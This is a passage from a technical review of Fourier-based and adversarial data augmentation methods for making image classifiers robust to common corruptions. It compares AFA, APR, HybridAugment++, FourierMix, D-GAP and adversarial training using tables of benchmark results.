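### A weak PRIME baseline

Vaish and colleagues trained their own PRIME network without a consistency loss, and it reached 49.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Modas and colleagues report 55.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, also without a consistency loss. This is higher than the 53.9% that Vaish and colleagues obtained by combining PRIME with AFA. The published network also has a higher clean accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 72.1% for the retrained network and 74.5% for PRIME with AFA.

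The likely reason is the length of training. Vaish and colleagues trained every ImageNet ResNet from random weights for 90 epochs. They say they retrained PRIME to study AFA without fine-tuning, which implies that the published PRIME network started from one already trained on ImageNet. Strong augmentations make the training images harder to learn from, so they often need more epochs. The retrained PRIME network's low clean accuracy suggests that it had not finished learning.

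Vaish and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix alone for 180 epochs does better on most corruptions than one trained with AugMix and AFA for 90. They attribute this exception to the longer training. But AFA uses two copies of each image, so 90 epochs with it take about as much computation as 180 epochs of ordinary training, which arguably makes this comparison fairer than one with equal epochs.

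A second copy may help PRIME in particular. PRIME distorts the main copy, but the AFA copy gets only the usual crops and flips before the waves are added. Half of the training images therefore keep their original shapes and textures, which may be why adding AFA to PRIME raises clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Training with a second copy that has no added waves could separate the effect of the waves from that of the extra images, but Vaish and colleagues do not report this test.

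Relative to standard training, the published PRIME network gains 15.8 points on ImageNet-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, while PRIME with AFA gains 14.7 and 14.3. PRIME with AFA therefore outperforms this stronger PRIME network only on ImageNet-C-bar, the benchmark that includes sine waves.

Better general training can also match AFA's effect. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe that has stronger augmentation and better optimisation. Its mCE is 66.5 on ImageNet-C and 66.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 68.0 and 69.4 for AFA alone. The scores are probably comparable, because both papers report the same mCE for the ordinary ResNet-50, 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. PRIME with AFA does better than the modern recipe, at 59.2 and 61.3, but it is unclear how much AFA would add to the modern recipe.

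### What the auxiliary layers contribute

Vaish and colleagues also tested the auxiliary layers by training ResNet-18 networks only on striped images, using a single set of normalisation values. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on corrupted images.

| Dataset | No AFA | AFA, main layers only | AFA with auxiliary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 73.7 | 92.4 / 83.3 | 94.7 / 88.2 |
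| CIFAR-100 | 78.3 / 48.3 | 72.3 / 58.7 | 77.9 / 62.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.6 / 23.9 | 59.0 / 28.9 | 62.5 / 33.4 |
| ImageNet | 68.9 / 32.9 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 68.2 / 35.9 |

On CIFAR, passing images augmented with sine waves through the main layers provides most of the gain in corruption accuracy but reduces clean accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The auxiliary version recovers nearly all of this loss and adds another 3 to 5 points on corrupted images. On ImageNet, the main-layer version barely improves corruption accuracy.

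Vaish and colleagues attribute the gain to the auxiliary components, meaning the separate normalisation and the second loss term. The experiment does not test these two separately, and the auxiliary version has other differences that could also contribute. It trains on images without waves as well as images with them, uses twice the computation, and has DuBIN (dual batch-and-instance normalisation) layers, which normalise some channels separately for each image.

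The transformer results suggest that separate normalisation is not essential. CCT has no auxiliary normalisation layers, yet AFA improves its accuracy on ImageNet-C by 8.0 points, slightly more than the 7.0-point gain for ResNet-50. Training on a plain and a striped copy together, with a label for each, may therefore be enough. The two-term loss still needs to be tested on convolutional networks with one shared set of normalisation values.

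When AFA was the only augmentation, Vaish and colleagues found that replacing the two-term loss with AugMix's consistency loss did not significantly improve robustness and gave slightly worse results on CIFAR-100. The consistency loss also requires extra computation for a third copy of each image.

### Heat maps with and without AFA

Corruption benchmarks measure resistance to single waves only indirectly, so Vaish and colleagues also drew Fourier heat maps for ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The ordinary network is very sensitive at low and middle-to-high frequencies, and networks trained with PRIME or TrivialAugment are still vulnerable there. Adding AFA to either method lowers the error, especially at middle-to-high frequencies. The maps for CCT show a similar improvement at low and middle-to-high frequencies.

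This result supports the claim that visual augmentations leave gaps in the spectrum that sine waves can fill. PRIME's filters cannot add a wave that an image lacks, but AFA trains the network directly on such waves, so the lower error in the heat maps is unsurprising.

The evidence for AFA is less exact than for AugSVF. Vaish and colleagues do not report the norm of the test waves or the mean and maximum error, so their maps show where AFA helps but not how well the network withstands a single-frequency attack. A worst-wave test of AFA on ImageNet would be informative, because the networks train on waves about as strong as those in the attack.

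Vaish and colleagues also found that training a ResNet-50 with AFA reduces the norm of its convolutional filters about as much as training with PRIME does, while AugMix has no such effect. They describe this as regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions. But batch normalisation removes the overall scale of a filter's output, so smaller weights need not mean that the network amplifies a wave less. Measuring the filters' gain at each frequency would be more relevant.

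### Random waves as adversarial images

Vaish and colleagues call AFA's striped images adversarial, although the program neither computes a gradient nor searches for a harmful wave. Whereas adversarial training targets the worst perturbation, the second term of AFA's loss is an average over random waves:

average over images and random waves of CE(prediction for clip(x + σ·A), y)

A network can have a low average loss and still fail on a few waves. "Adversarial" here refers to the distribution of the images. The waves move the images far enough from ordinary photographs to disrupt a network that has not trained on such images.

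They offer two kinds of evidence for this view. In one test, they made 100 versions of each of three ImageNet images from different classes with AFA, with visual augmentations and with a gradient-based attack. They passed these through a normally trained ResNet-50 and plotted its internal features along the two directions in which they varied most. The AFA plot looked more like the attack plot than the visual augmentation plots. However, three images compared by eye are weak evidence, and the test did not include Gaussian noise. If equally strong random noise gave a similar plot, the resemblance would show only that the disturbance is large.

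Vaish and colleagues also found that the learned values of γ and β in the main and auxiliary sets differ most in the early layers and become more similar deeper in the network. This suggests that the early layers must treat striped images differently, while later layers extract similar features from both copies. The difference is good evidence of a shift in the data, but not of an attack in the usual sense. The distinction matters because networks trained with AFA kept almost no accuracy against gradient-based attacks in Kuiper's tests.

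The wording comes partly from AugMax, from which AFA also takes its two sets of normalisation values. AugMax uses gradients to search for the combination of AugMix operations that most increases the network's loss. This takes eight times the computation of standard training. AFA replaces the search with random waves and reaches similar corruption accuracy. With AugMix on the main copy and the same consistency loss, a ResNet-18 scores 90.0% on CIFAR-10-C with AFA and 90.4% with AugMax. On ImageNet-C, it scores 36.8% with AFA and 36.5% with AugMax.

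AFA's two-term loss raises its accuracy on ImageNet-C to 41.1%, which Vaish and colleagues present as an advantage over AugMax. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the change of loss, since the two methods differ by only 0.3 points when they use the same loss. For common corruptions, a compute-intensive search for harmful images therefore seems to offer little benefit over random waves.

### An extension to medical scans

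No one seems to have independently replicated the ImageNet results, but AFA's first author has extended the method to another task. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline parts of the heart and the prostate in magnetic resonance (MRI) scans. They combined AFA with the eight standard augmentations of nnU-Net, a widely used medical imaging system, and with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

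This version of AFA computes the Fourier transform of the scan, adds a random positive number to one coefficient and transforms the result back. Choosing a coefficient from the existing spectrum avoids aliasing, because the spectrum contains no frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. If every coefficient is equally likely to be chosen, most of the added waves will have high frequencies, because most coefficients in the spectrum do.

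The main test applied 14 kinds of simulated damage at five severities. The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The last two columns give scores on scans from a different dataset, without simulated damage.

| Augmentation | Heart, damaged | Prostate, damaged | Heart, other dataset | Prostate, other dataset |
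|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.870 | 0.705 |
| Standard and MixUp | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.880 | 0.737 |
| Standard and AFA | 0.850 | 0.760 | 0.874 | 0.718 |
| Standard, MixUp and AFA | 0.862 | 0.770 | 0.880 | 0.732 |

On the damaged scans, AFA helps slightly more than MixUp, and combining the two works best. With AFA, the Dice score on undamaged heart scans falls only from 0.925 to 0.920. Training and test overlap here too, because one of the 14 kinds of damage is spike noise. An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients, so a spike in one coefficient produces stripes across the image, much like AFA's waves. However, combining MixUp and AFA improved performance on the other 13 kinds as well.

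AFA helps less on scans from another dataset, where the scanners, settings and patients differ, than on simulated damage. It raises the Dice score by 0.004 for the heart and 0.013 for the prostate, and MixUp raises both scores more. Adding AFA to MixUp leaves the heart score unchanged and slightly lowers the prostate score. Simulated damage mostly changes the image signal, whereas a new dataset also includes different anatomy, which the waves AFA adds do not reproduce.

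## Mixing and perturbing amplitude spectra

AFA adds new waves to an image, while other methods change the amplitudes or phases of the waves already in it. PRIME's random filters also do this, but their gains vary smoothly across the spectrum. Methods that work directly on the Fourier coefficients can set each wave's amplitude separately, often by taking it from a second image.

### Amplitude-Phase Recombination

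Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, build training images from the phase spectrum of one picture and the amplitude spectrum of another. For an image xᵢ with label yᵢ and a second image xⱼ, their method (APR) does the following:

1. It takes the Fourier transform of both images and splits each coefficient into an amplitude A and a phase P.
2. It combines the phases of xᵢ with the amplitudes of xⱼ.
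3. It transforms the result back into an image and gives it the label yᵢ.

x_aug = IDFT[A(xⱼ) · exp(i·P(xᵢ))]

IDFT is the inverse discrete Fourier transform. In APR-P, the paired version, xⱼ is another image from the same batch. In APR-S, the single-image version, both inputs are copies of one image, each distorted separately with AugMix's operations. APR-SP combines the two.

APR replaces the amplitude at every frequency. The amplitude at frequency zero is the sum of the pixel values, so even the average colour comes from xⱼ. The method therefore assumes that the positions of the waves are enough to identify the object, whatever their strengths.

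### The argument for relying on phase

Chen and colleagues base this assumption on perception research, including work by Oppenheim and Lim from 1981, which suggests that people recognise pictures mainly by phase. In one example, they combine the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. A person sees a revolver, but a convolutional network classifies the image as a jigsaw puzzle. They show similar results for pairs of CIFAR-10 images.

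Phase matters to people because it determines where edges are. At an edge, waves of many frequencies pass from dark to light at the same place. Changing their amplitudes makes the edge sharper, softer or fainter but leaves it roughly in place, whereas the edge disappears if their phases change so that the waves no longer line up. Photographs also have broadly similar amplitude spectra, so swapping the spectra of two photographs usually leaves both recognisable.

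Amplitude may be easier for a convolutional network to use than phase. Amplitudes stay the same when an object moves across the image, and most convolutional classifiers average their filter responses over the whole image before the final layer. This average can easily measure a frequency's strength. To use phase, the network has to detect how waves line up.

The direct evidence that networks rely more on amplitude than on phase is weaker than the examples suggest. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on images that kept the original amplitudes or phases only in a low, middle or high band. Accuracy varied more when they removed amplitudes than phases, which they interpret as reliance on amplitude. But they replaced each missing amplitude with 1, which by their definition of the Fourier transform gives a wave of at most half a brightness level out of 255 on a 32×32 image. At low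 frequencies, this practically deletes the wave along with its phase, so the comparison is biased towards finding that amplitude matters more.

Another experiment supports the choice of label. Chen and colleagues gave a network two output layers, one to predict the class of the phase image and one to predict the class of the amplitude image, and varied the weight of each. Accuracy rose as they gave the phase prediction more weight, especially on corrupted images.

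### What recombination improves

On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet's error falls from 26.9% with ordinary training to 18.3% with APR-P, 10.6% with APR-S and 9.1% with APR-SP, compared with 11.2% for AugMix. APR-P is the clearest test of the phase argument because it uses no visual operations beyond flips and crops. It removes about a third of the error, as training on sine waves alone did in the AugSVF experiments.

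APR-S benefits from AugMix's operations as well as from recombination. But recombination probably contributes a substantial part of the gain, because APR-S has a lower error than the 13.1% that AugMix gives without its consistency loss, which APR-S doesn't use either. None of the three versions raises the Wide ResNet's error on clean images.

The ImageNet results show which kinds of corruption APR helps against. The table gives a ResNet-50's error on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's, except in the last row.

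| | Standard | AugMix | APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 65 | 55 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 70 | 68 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 66 | 68 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 66 | 80 |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 79 | 83 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 | 49 |
| Contrast | 79 | 58 | 57 |
| mCE, all 15 corruptions | 80.6 | 68.4 | 65.0 |
| Clean error (%) | 23.9 | 22.4 | 24.4 |

APR-SP improves greatly on fog and contrast. A loss of contrast changes only the amplitudes, whereas zoom blur, glass blur and elastic distortion disturb the phases because they move parts of the image by different amounts. APR-SP does worse than AugMix on all three of these and gains nothing on zoom blur. Noise is an exception to this pattern, since APR-SP also improves greatly on it even though noise scrambles the phases of low-amplitude components. Training on images with swapped amplitudes may teach the network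 to rely less on faint detail.

The mCE values are not directly comparable with those for AFA, because the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 80.6 here and 76.7 there.

Chen and colleagues also drew Fourier heat maps for CIFAR-10. The ordinary network's error exceeds 80% at high frequencies. APR-P lowers the error throughout, especially at low and middle frequencies. APR-S helps at high frequencies but leaves the network vulnerable at middle frequencies, and APR-SP reduces the error at most frequencies. Like PRIME, APR thus gives some resistance to added waves without training on them. A single wave can overwhelm the phase in only one cell of the spectrum and its mirror image, so a network that uses phases from many frequencies can still rely on the others.

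The strength of the test waves is unclear. Chen and colleagues give a norm of 15, which would mean a peak of 0.66 on a 32×32 image with brightness from 0 to 1. A wave that strong would hide most pictures, yet the ordinary network still performs adequately at the lowest frequencies. The norm probably refers to rescaled pixel values, so these maps are hard to compare with others.

APR's assumption should fail for classes defined by texture. Gravel and sand differ mainly in how strong each frequency is, while the exact position of each grain is accidental. APR-P could give an image the amplitudes of gravel and the label "sand", which would train the network to ignore the most useful evidence. APR-S is safer because both spectra come from the same image. Chen and colleagues did not test this case. ImageNet includes a few texture-like classes, such as velvet and honeycomb, but lower accuracy on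 them would barely change an average over a thousand classes.

### HybridAugment++

Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, combine APR with an exchange of fine detail. Their simpler method, HybridAugment, takes the low frequencies of one image and the high frequencies of another:

x_aug = LF(xᵢ) + HF(xⱼ), with LF(x) = blur(x) and HF(x) = x − blur(x)

The new image keeps the label of xᵢ. When Yucel and colleagues used the label of the high-frequency image instead, performance dropped severely. Like APR, the method has a paired version and a single-image version, which takes the two parts from differently distorted copies of one image.

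HybridAugment++ adds a third image, x_z, whose amplitudes replace those of the low-frequency part:

x_aug = APR(LF(xᵢ), x_z) + HF(xⱼ)

In HybridAugment, most of the fine detail still comes from xᵢ because the blur is mild. Yucel and colleagues use a 3×3 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.5, whose weights along one axis are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. This filter keeps 57% of the amplitude of the finest horizontal or vertical stripes, 79% for stripes that repeat every four pixels and 98% for stripes that repeat every sixteen. LF(xᵢ) also has the same phases as xᵢ, so the APR step in HybridAugment++ affects the whole spectrum.

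Yucel and colleagues trained five convolutional architectures on CIFAR for 200 epochs. They applied the paired version with probability 0.6 and the single-image version with probability 0.5, and computed the loss on both the original and the augmented batch. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over the architectures. Yucel and colleagues label the corruption results mCE, but these are plain error rates, since the baselines match those of Chen and colleagues.

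| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 54.7 | 5.8 | 27.1 |
| APR, paired | 19.1 | 47.0 | 5.0 | 29.7 |
| HybridAugment, paired | 18.3 | 44.0 | 7.1 | 28.9 |
| HybridAugment++, paired | 14.5 | 40.7 | 7.7 | 29.2 |
| APR, single-image | 11.7 | 36.0 | 5.1 | 23.4 |
| HybridAugment, single-image | 14.1 | 38.7 | 5.1 | 23.1 |
| HybridAugment++, single-image | 10.9 | 34.6 | 4.9 | 23.2 |
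| APR, both | 9.8 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 23.5 |
| HybridAugment, both | 10.4 | 34.0 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| HybridAugment++, both | 8.9 | 31.5 | 4.9 | 23.6 |

The paired HybridAugment++ has a clearly lower corruption error than exchanging detail or mixing amplitudes alone, so the two methods help in different ways. But the complete HybridAugment++ improves on the complete APR by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.9 on CIFAR-100-C, a diminishing return similar to that of sine waves.

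HybridAugment assumes that fine detail matters little for the label, and the paired results show that this assumption reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, exchanging detail between images raises the clean error from 5.8% to 7.1%, while APR-P lowers it to 5.0%. An earlier method restricted the exchange to images of the same class to avoid contradictory detail. In a reimplementation by Yucel and colleagues, it reached nearly the same clean error as HybridAugment (7.0%) but a higher corruption error (20.3%). The assumption would do most harm where only fine patterns separate the classes, as with closely related fabrics or tissue types.

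On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with HybridAugment++ has an mCE of 67.3 and a clean error of 23.7%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 23.9%. Its mCE is lower than the 68.9 that Yucel and colleagues list for APR-SP, but higher than the 65.0 that Chen and colleagues originally reported. If the original figure is right, APR-SP is more robust than HybridAugment++ but less accurate on clean images.

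A stronger blur lowers the mCE to 65.8 but raises the clean error to 25.5%. It also increases the error on ImageNet-C-bar, so the best setting depends on the corruptions expected in use. HybridAugment++ also lowers the mCE of a Swin-Tiny transformer from 59.5 to 54.8, but reduces its clean accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%.

Methods that do not work on frequencies have since reached lower errors on CIFAR. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) train on synthetic images and use style transfer, which repaints a picture with the colours and textures of another. They report errors of 6.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 25.1% on CIFAR-100-C. The best single architecture with HybridAugment++ had errors of 7.9% and 28.8%, but it was trained without synthetic images, so the results are not directly comparable.

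### Certified classifiers and low frequencies

Corruption benchmarks measure how often a network errs, but they guarantee nothing about perturbations outside the test. A certified classifier provides such a guarantee, a radius around each image within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Randomised smoothing is the main way to obtain one for large networks. It classifies many copies of an image x with different Gaussian noise δ of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

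R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58. In practice, the program estimates the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty. The average certified radius over a test set counts misclassified images as zero.

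In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues found that these guarantees shrink sharply under low-frequency corruptions. They classed fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast as low-frequency, and noise, pixelation and JPEG compression as high-frequency. For a ResNet-110 trained on Gaussian noise, the average radius is 0.461 on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.435 under high-frequency corruptions and 0.301 under low-frequency ones. It is only 0.187 for fog and 0.137 for contrast. Two more elaborate training methods give larger radii but have the same weakness.

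Training with Gaussian noise did similar harm in the 2019 experiments. A smoothed classifier has to train on such noise because it must recognise noisy copies of an image. But noise training cannot fully explain the weakness, since Sun and colleagues also found it in a certification method that does not use smoothing.

Part of the loss is also unavoidable. Smoothing adds the same amount of noise even when fog or low contrast makes the image fainter. Adding noise of 0.25 to an image with 30% of its contrast is equivalent, apart from a rescaling, to adding noise of 0.83 to the original. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortcoming of the training methods, because robust networks without certificates stay accurate on the same images. But those networks do not have to classify images with added noise. Under brightness changes, which keep most of the contrast, the radius is 0.439, almost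 as large as on clean images.

The heat maps are better evidence of a real weakness because adding a wave does not fade the picture. For waves of norm 4, the average radius stays below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies but is much larger at high ones.

### FourierMix

FourierMix, the augmentation that Sun and colleagues propose, is meant to cover the spectrum more evenly than Gaussian noise does. It perturbs every wave in proportion to the wave's own strength:

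A′(u,v) = A(u,v) · a, with a drawn uniformly between 1 − s_A and 1 + s_A

P′(u,v) = P(u,v) + φ, with φ drawn between −s_P and s_P

The random shift φ follows a normal distribution cut off at ±s_P, with a standard deviation so large that all values in the range are almost equally likely. On CIFAR, s_A lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and s_P between 15 and 45 degrees. On ImageNet, s_P lies between 45 and 135 degrees.

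Like those of PRIME's filters, FourierMix's changes have a frequency profile similar to the image's own, but FourierMix perturbs neighbouring waves independently. It also perturbs phase strongly. Shifting a wave by 45 degrees changes it by 77% of its amplitude, more than the largest amplitude change on CIFAR, and a shift of 135 degrees nearly reverses it. FourierMix therefore assumes that moderate changes to either amplitude or phase leave the label intact, whereas APR assumes that only amplitude is irrelevant. FourierMix's assumption should fail when a class depends on precise alignment, as with small text or thin lines.

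The program then blends the result with a geometrically transformed copy, such as a rotated one, combines several such blends, and mixes in the original, as AugMix does. The perturbed spectra contribute about a quarter of the final image on average.

FourierMix also uses a two-level consistency loss. It makes two augmented versions of each image, then makes two copies of the original and of each version with different Gaussian noise, for six inputs in total. The lower level penalises different predictions for two noisy copies of the same version, because a large radius requires stable predictions under noise. The upper level penalises differences between the versions' average predictions. Only the predictions for the noisy originals have to match the label.

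The table shows average certified radii. "Simple consistency" means agreement between noisy copies for Gaussian noise, and agreement between augmented versions for AugMix and FourierMix.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | Low-frequency part | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C | Low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 |
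| Gaussian noise, simple consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.220 |
| AugMix, simple consistency | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.357 | 0.717 | 0.391 | 0.238 |
| FourierMix, simple consistency | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.375 | 0.751 | 0.399 | 0.242 |
| FourierMix, two-level consistency | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.239 |

Most of the improvement comes from the consistency loss. On CIFAR-10-C, the complete method raises the radius by 0.097, and the consistency loss without FourierMix provides 0.076 of this gain. On ImageNet-C, it provides nearly all of the gain. FourierMix contributes more on low-frequency corruptions, where it accounts for almost half of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. But the guarantee for fog on ImageNet remains close to useless, with the radius rising from 0.013 to 0.041.

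On ImageNet-C-bar, FourierMix with simple consistency roughly doubles the radius for plasma noise and raises it from 0.395 to 0.544 for brown noise. Both types of noise are strongest at low frequencies. For single-frequency noise, the radius rises only from 0.408 to 0.417. Scaling the waves already in an image therefore seems to give little extra protection against added waves, at least for a network that already trains on Gaussian noise.

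Sun and colleagues also tried FACT, which mixes the amplitude spectra of different images less strongly than APR-P does. With simple consistency, FACT reaches a radius of 0.410 on CIFAR-10-C, below the 0.439 for Gaussian noise with consistency. Mixing amplitudes may therefore not help certified classifiers, but the networks with additional augmentations apparently received Gaussian noise on only half of their training images, which may have reduced their radii.

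Sun and colleagues created CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F to test more of the spectrum. Each has 192 test sets, with noise centred on different frequencies. When both methods use the two-level loss, FourierMix beats AugMix by an average of 11.8% on CIFAR-10-F and 16.0% on CIFAR-100-F. The noise is stronger at frequencies where clean images have more energy. This resembles FourierMix's perturbations, so the benchmarks may favour that method somewhat.

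### Mixing guided by gradients

APR and FourierMix change each frequency by a random amount. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's gradients to set the amount. It studies domain shift, where a network has labelled images from one source, such as a hospital or a set of wildlife cameras, and must classify images from another. The method also needs unlabelled images from the new source during training.

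For a labelled image x₁ and an image x₂ from the new source, D-GAP first measures how strongly the loss depends on each amplitude of x₁:

G(u,v) = |∂loss / ∂A₁(u,v)|

It then standardises G, passes it through a sigmoid function to obtain a mixing weight D between 0 and 1, and clips extreme weights. The new amplitude is

A_mix(u,v) = [1 − D(u,v)] · A₁(u,v) + D(u,v) · A₂(u,v)

A frequency of average sensitivity gets a weight of 0.5, and one a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. The phases of x₁ stay unchanged. D-GAP mixes amplitudes only in a central square half as wide as the spectrum, so this step does not change the finest detail. Because amplitude mixing can blur an image or add artefacts, D-GAP finally blends the result with a pixel average of x₁ and x₂.

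The table gives results on the new source in per cent. Two datasets use accuracy, and the other two use the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. BirdCalls consists of sound recordings.

| Training | iWildCam (F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | BirdCalls (F1) | Galaxy10 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
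| Amplitude mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Both, fixed low-frequency weights | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Both, gradient-guided weights | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Amplitude mixing provides most of the gain. Gradient guidance adds between 0.3 and 2.9 points over fixed low-frequency weights. The complete method takes 3.7 times as long per training step as ordinary training. These datasets test changes of camera, microscope, microphone and telescope, so the results do not show how D-GAP would perform on common corruptions.

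Texture presumably also matters for diagnosis in Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue with and without tumours, yet amplitude mixing improves accuracy there. D-GAP mixes amplitudes only partly and keeps the finest detail, so it may mainly change the staining colour, which differs between hospitals. Exchanging amplitudes completely, as APR-P does, would be a harder test.

D-GAP assumes that the amplitudes the network depends on most are specific to the source and therefore safe to replace. But a large gradient shows only that an amplitude affects the loss, and amplitudes at frequencies that identify the object also affect it. Wang and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the most sensitive tenth of frequencies across groups of images. On Galaxy10, the overlap was 0.555 for different classes from the same source and 0.545 for the same class from different sources. On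 Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, the corresponding overlaps were 0.304 and 0.277. The sensitive frequencies depend slightly more on the source than on the class, but the difference is too small to show that D-GAP spares the frequencies that identify the object.

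## Adversarial training compared with spectral augmentation

D-GAP uses gradients to decide how to mix the spectra of two images, while adversarial training uses them to attack a single image. Adversarial training earned a poor reputation on common corruptions in early tests, including the 2019 comparison, where its mCE was worse than with no defence.

### How the perturbation limit changes the verdict

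Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trace this reputation largely to the limit on how much training attacks can change each pixel. Earlier studies had not adjusted this limit for corruptions and usually set it at 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with that limit had a corruption accuracy of 73.8%, slightly below the 74.6% from ordinary training. With a limit of 1/255, its accuracy was 82.7%.

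Limiting the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel gave slightly better results. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several of these limits. A limit of 0 means ordinary training.

| ℓ2 limit in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
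| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The best average comes at a limit of 0.1, a fifth of the value researchers commonly use against ℓ2 attacks. A perturbation of norm 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a colour image, changes each value by less than half a brightness level out of 255. The corruptions have norms between about 0.4 and 13, so training on invisible changes makes the network more robust to much larger ones. According to Kireev and colleagues, larger limits give a lower average because they reduce accuracy on clean images, and corruption accuracy falls with it.

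A small limit does not remove the weakness to fog and contrast. At the best setting, accuracy is still 11 points lower on fog and 13 points lower on contrast than with ordinary training. Both losses already appear at a limit of 0.01.

Most of the average gain comes from the three noise corruptions, where accuracy at a limit of 0.1 rises from 53% to 82%. Accuracy on the other twelve rises only from 80% to 84%. Training with random Gaussian noise also reaches 84% on those twelve if half of the training images stay clean. When every image received noise of the same strength, the network specialised in that strength and did worse on images with less noise, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. Leaving half of the images clean raised accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training's apparent advantage over random noise therefore depends partly on how researchers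 apply the noise.

The benefit nearly disappears on larger images. On ImageNet-100, adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7% with a per-pixel limit and to 48.4% with an ℓ2 limit. These are the best results from a search over several limits, so a poorly chosen limit does not explain the small gain.

### A perceptual limit

The ℓ2 norm is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms recognition. On CIFAR-10-C, the most severe brightness change has a norm of 13 and the most severe fog has a norm of 10, yet fog causes far more errors. A measure called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) ranks them the other way round, at 0.13 and 0.33. It compares the outputs of a neural network's layers for the two images:

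d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and αₗ is that layer's weight. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks a network's error rate better than the ℓ2 norm does for every group of corruptions except noise.

Training directly against an LPIPS limit is expensive, because the program has to search for pixel changes whose effects on many layers stay within the limit. Kireev and colleagues avoid this search with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which changes the layer outputs directly. At the input and at several later layers, the program computes the gradient ∇ₗ of the loss with respect to the layer's output and adds

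δₗ = εₗ · ∇ₗ / ‖∇ₗ‖

Each layer has its own limit εₗ, and the program takes only one step. The method is a relaxation because the altered outputs need not correspond to any real image.

RLAT scores 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, only 0.7 and 0.4 points more than ℓ2 adversarial training. The standard deviation over three CIFAR-10 runs was 0.2 points, so the CIFAR-10-C gain is probably real. RLAT does slightly worse than ℓ2 adversarial training on fog and contrast.

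### Random augmentations on the same corruptions

Spectral augmentation and AugMix do clearly better on corruptions than any of these versions of adversarial training. The table gives ResNet-18 accuracy in per cent. The first four rows come from Kireev and colleagues, the AFA row from Vaish and colleagues, and the PRIME row from Modas and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
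|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit | 93.6 | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| AugMix, consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AFA | 94.7 | 88.2 | – |
| PRIME, consistency loss | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71.6 |

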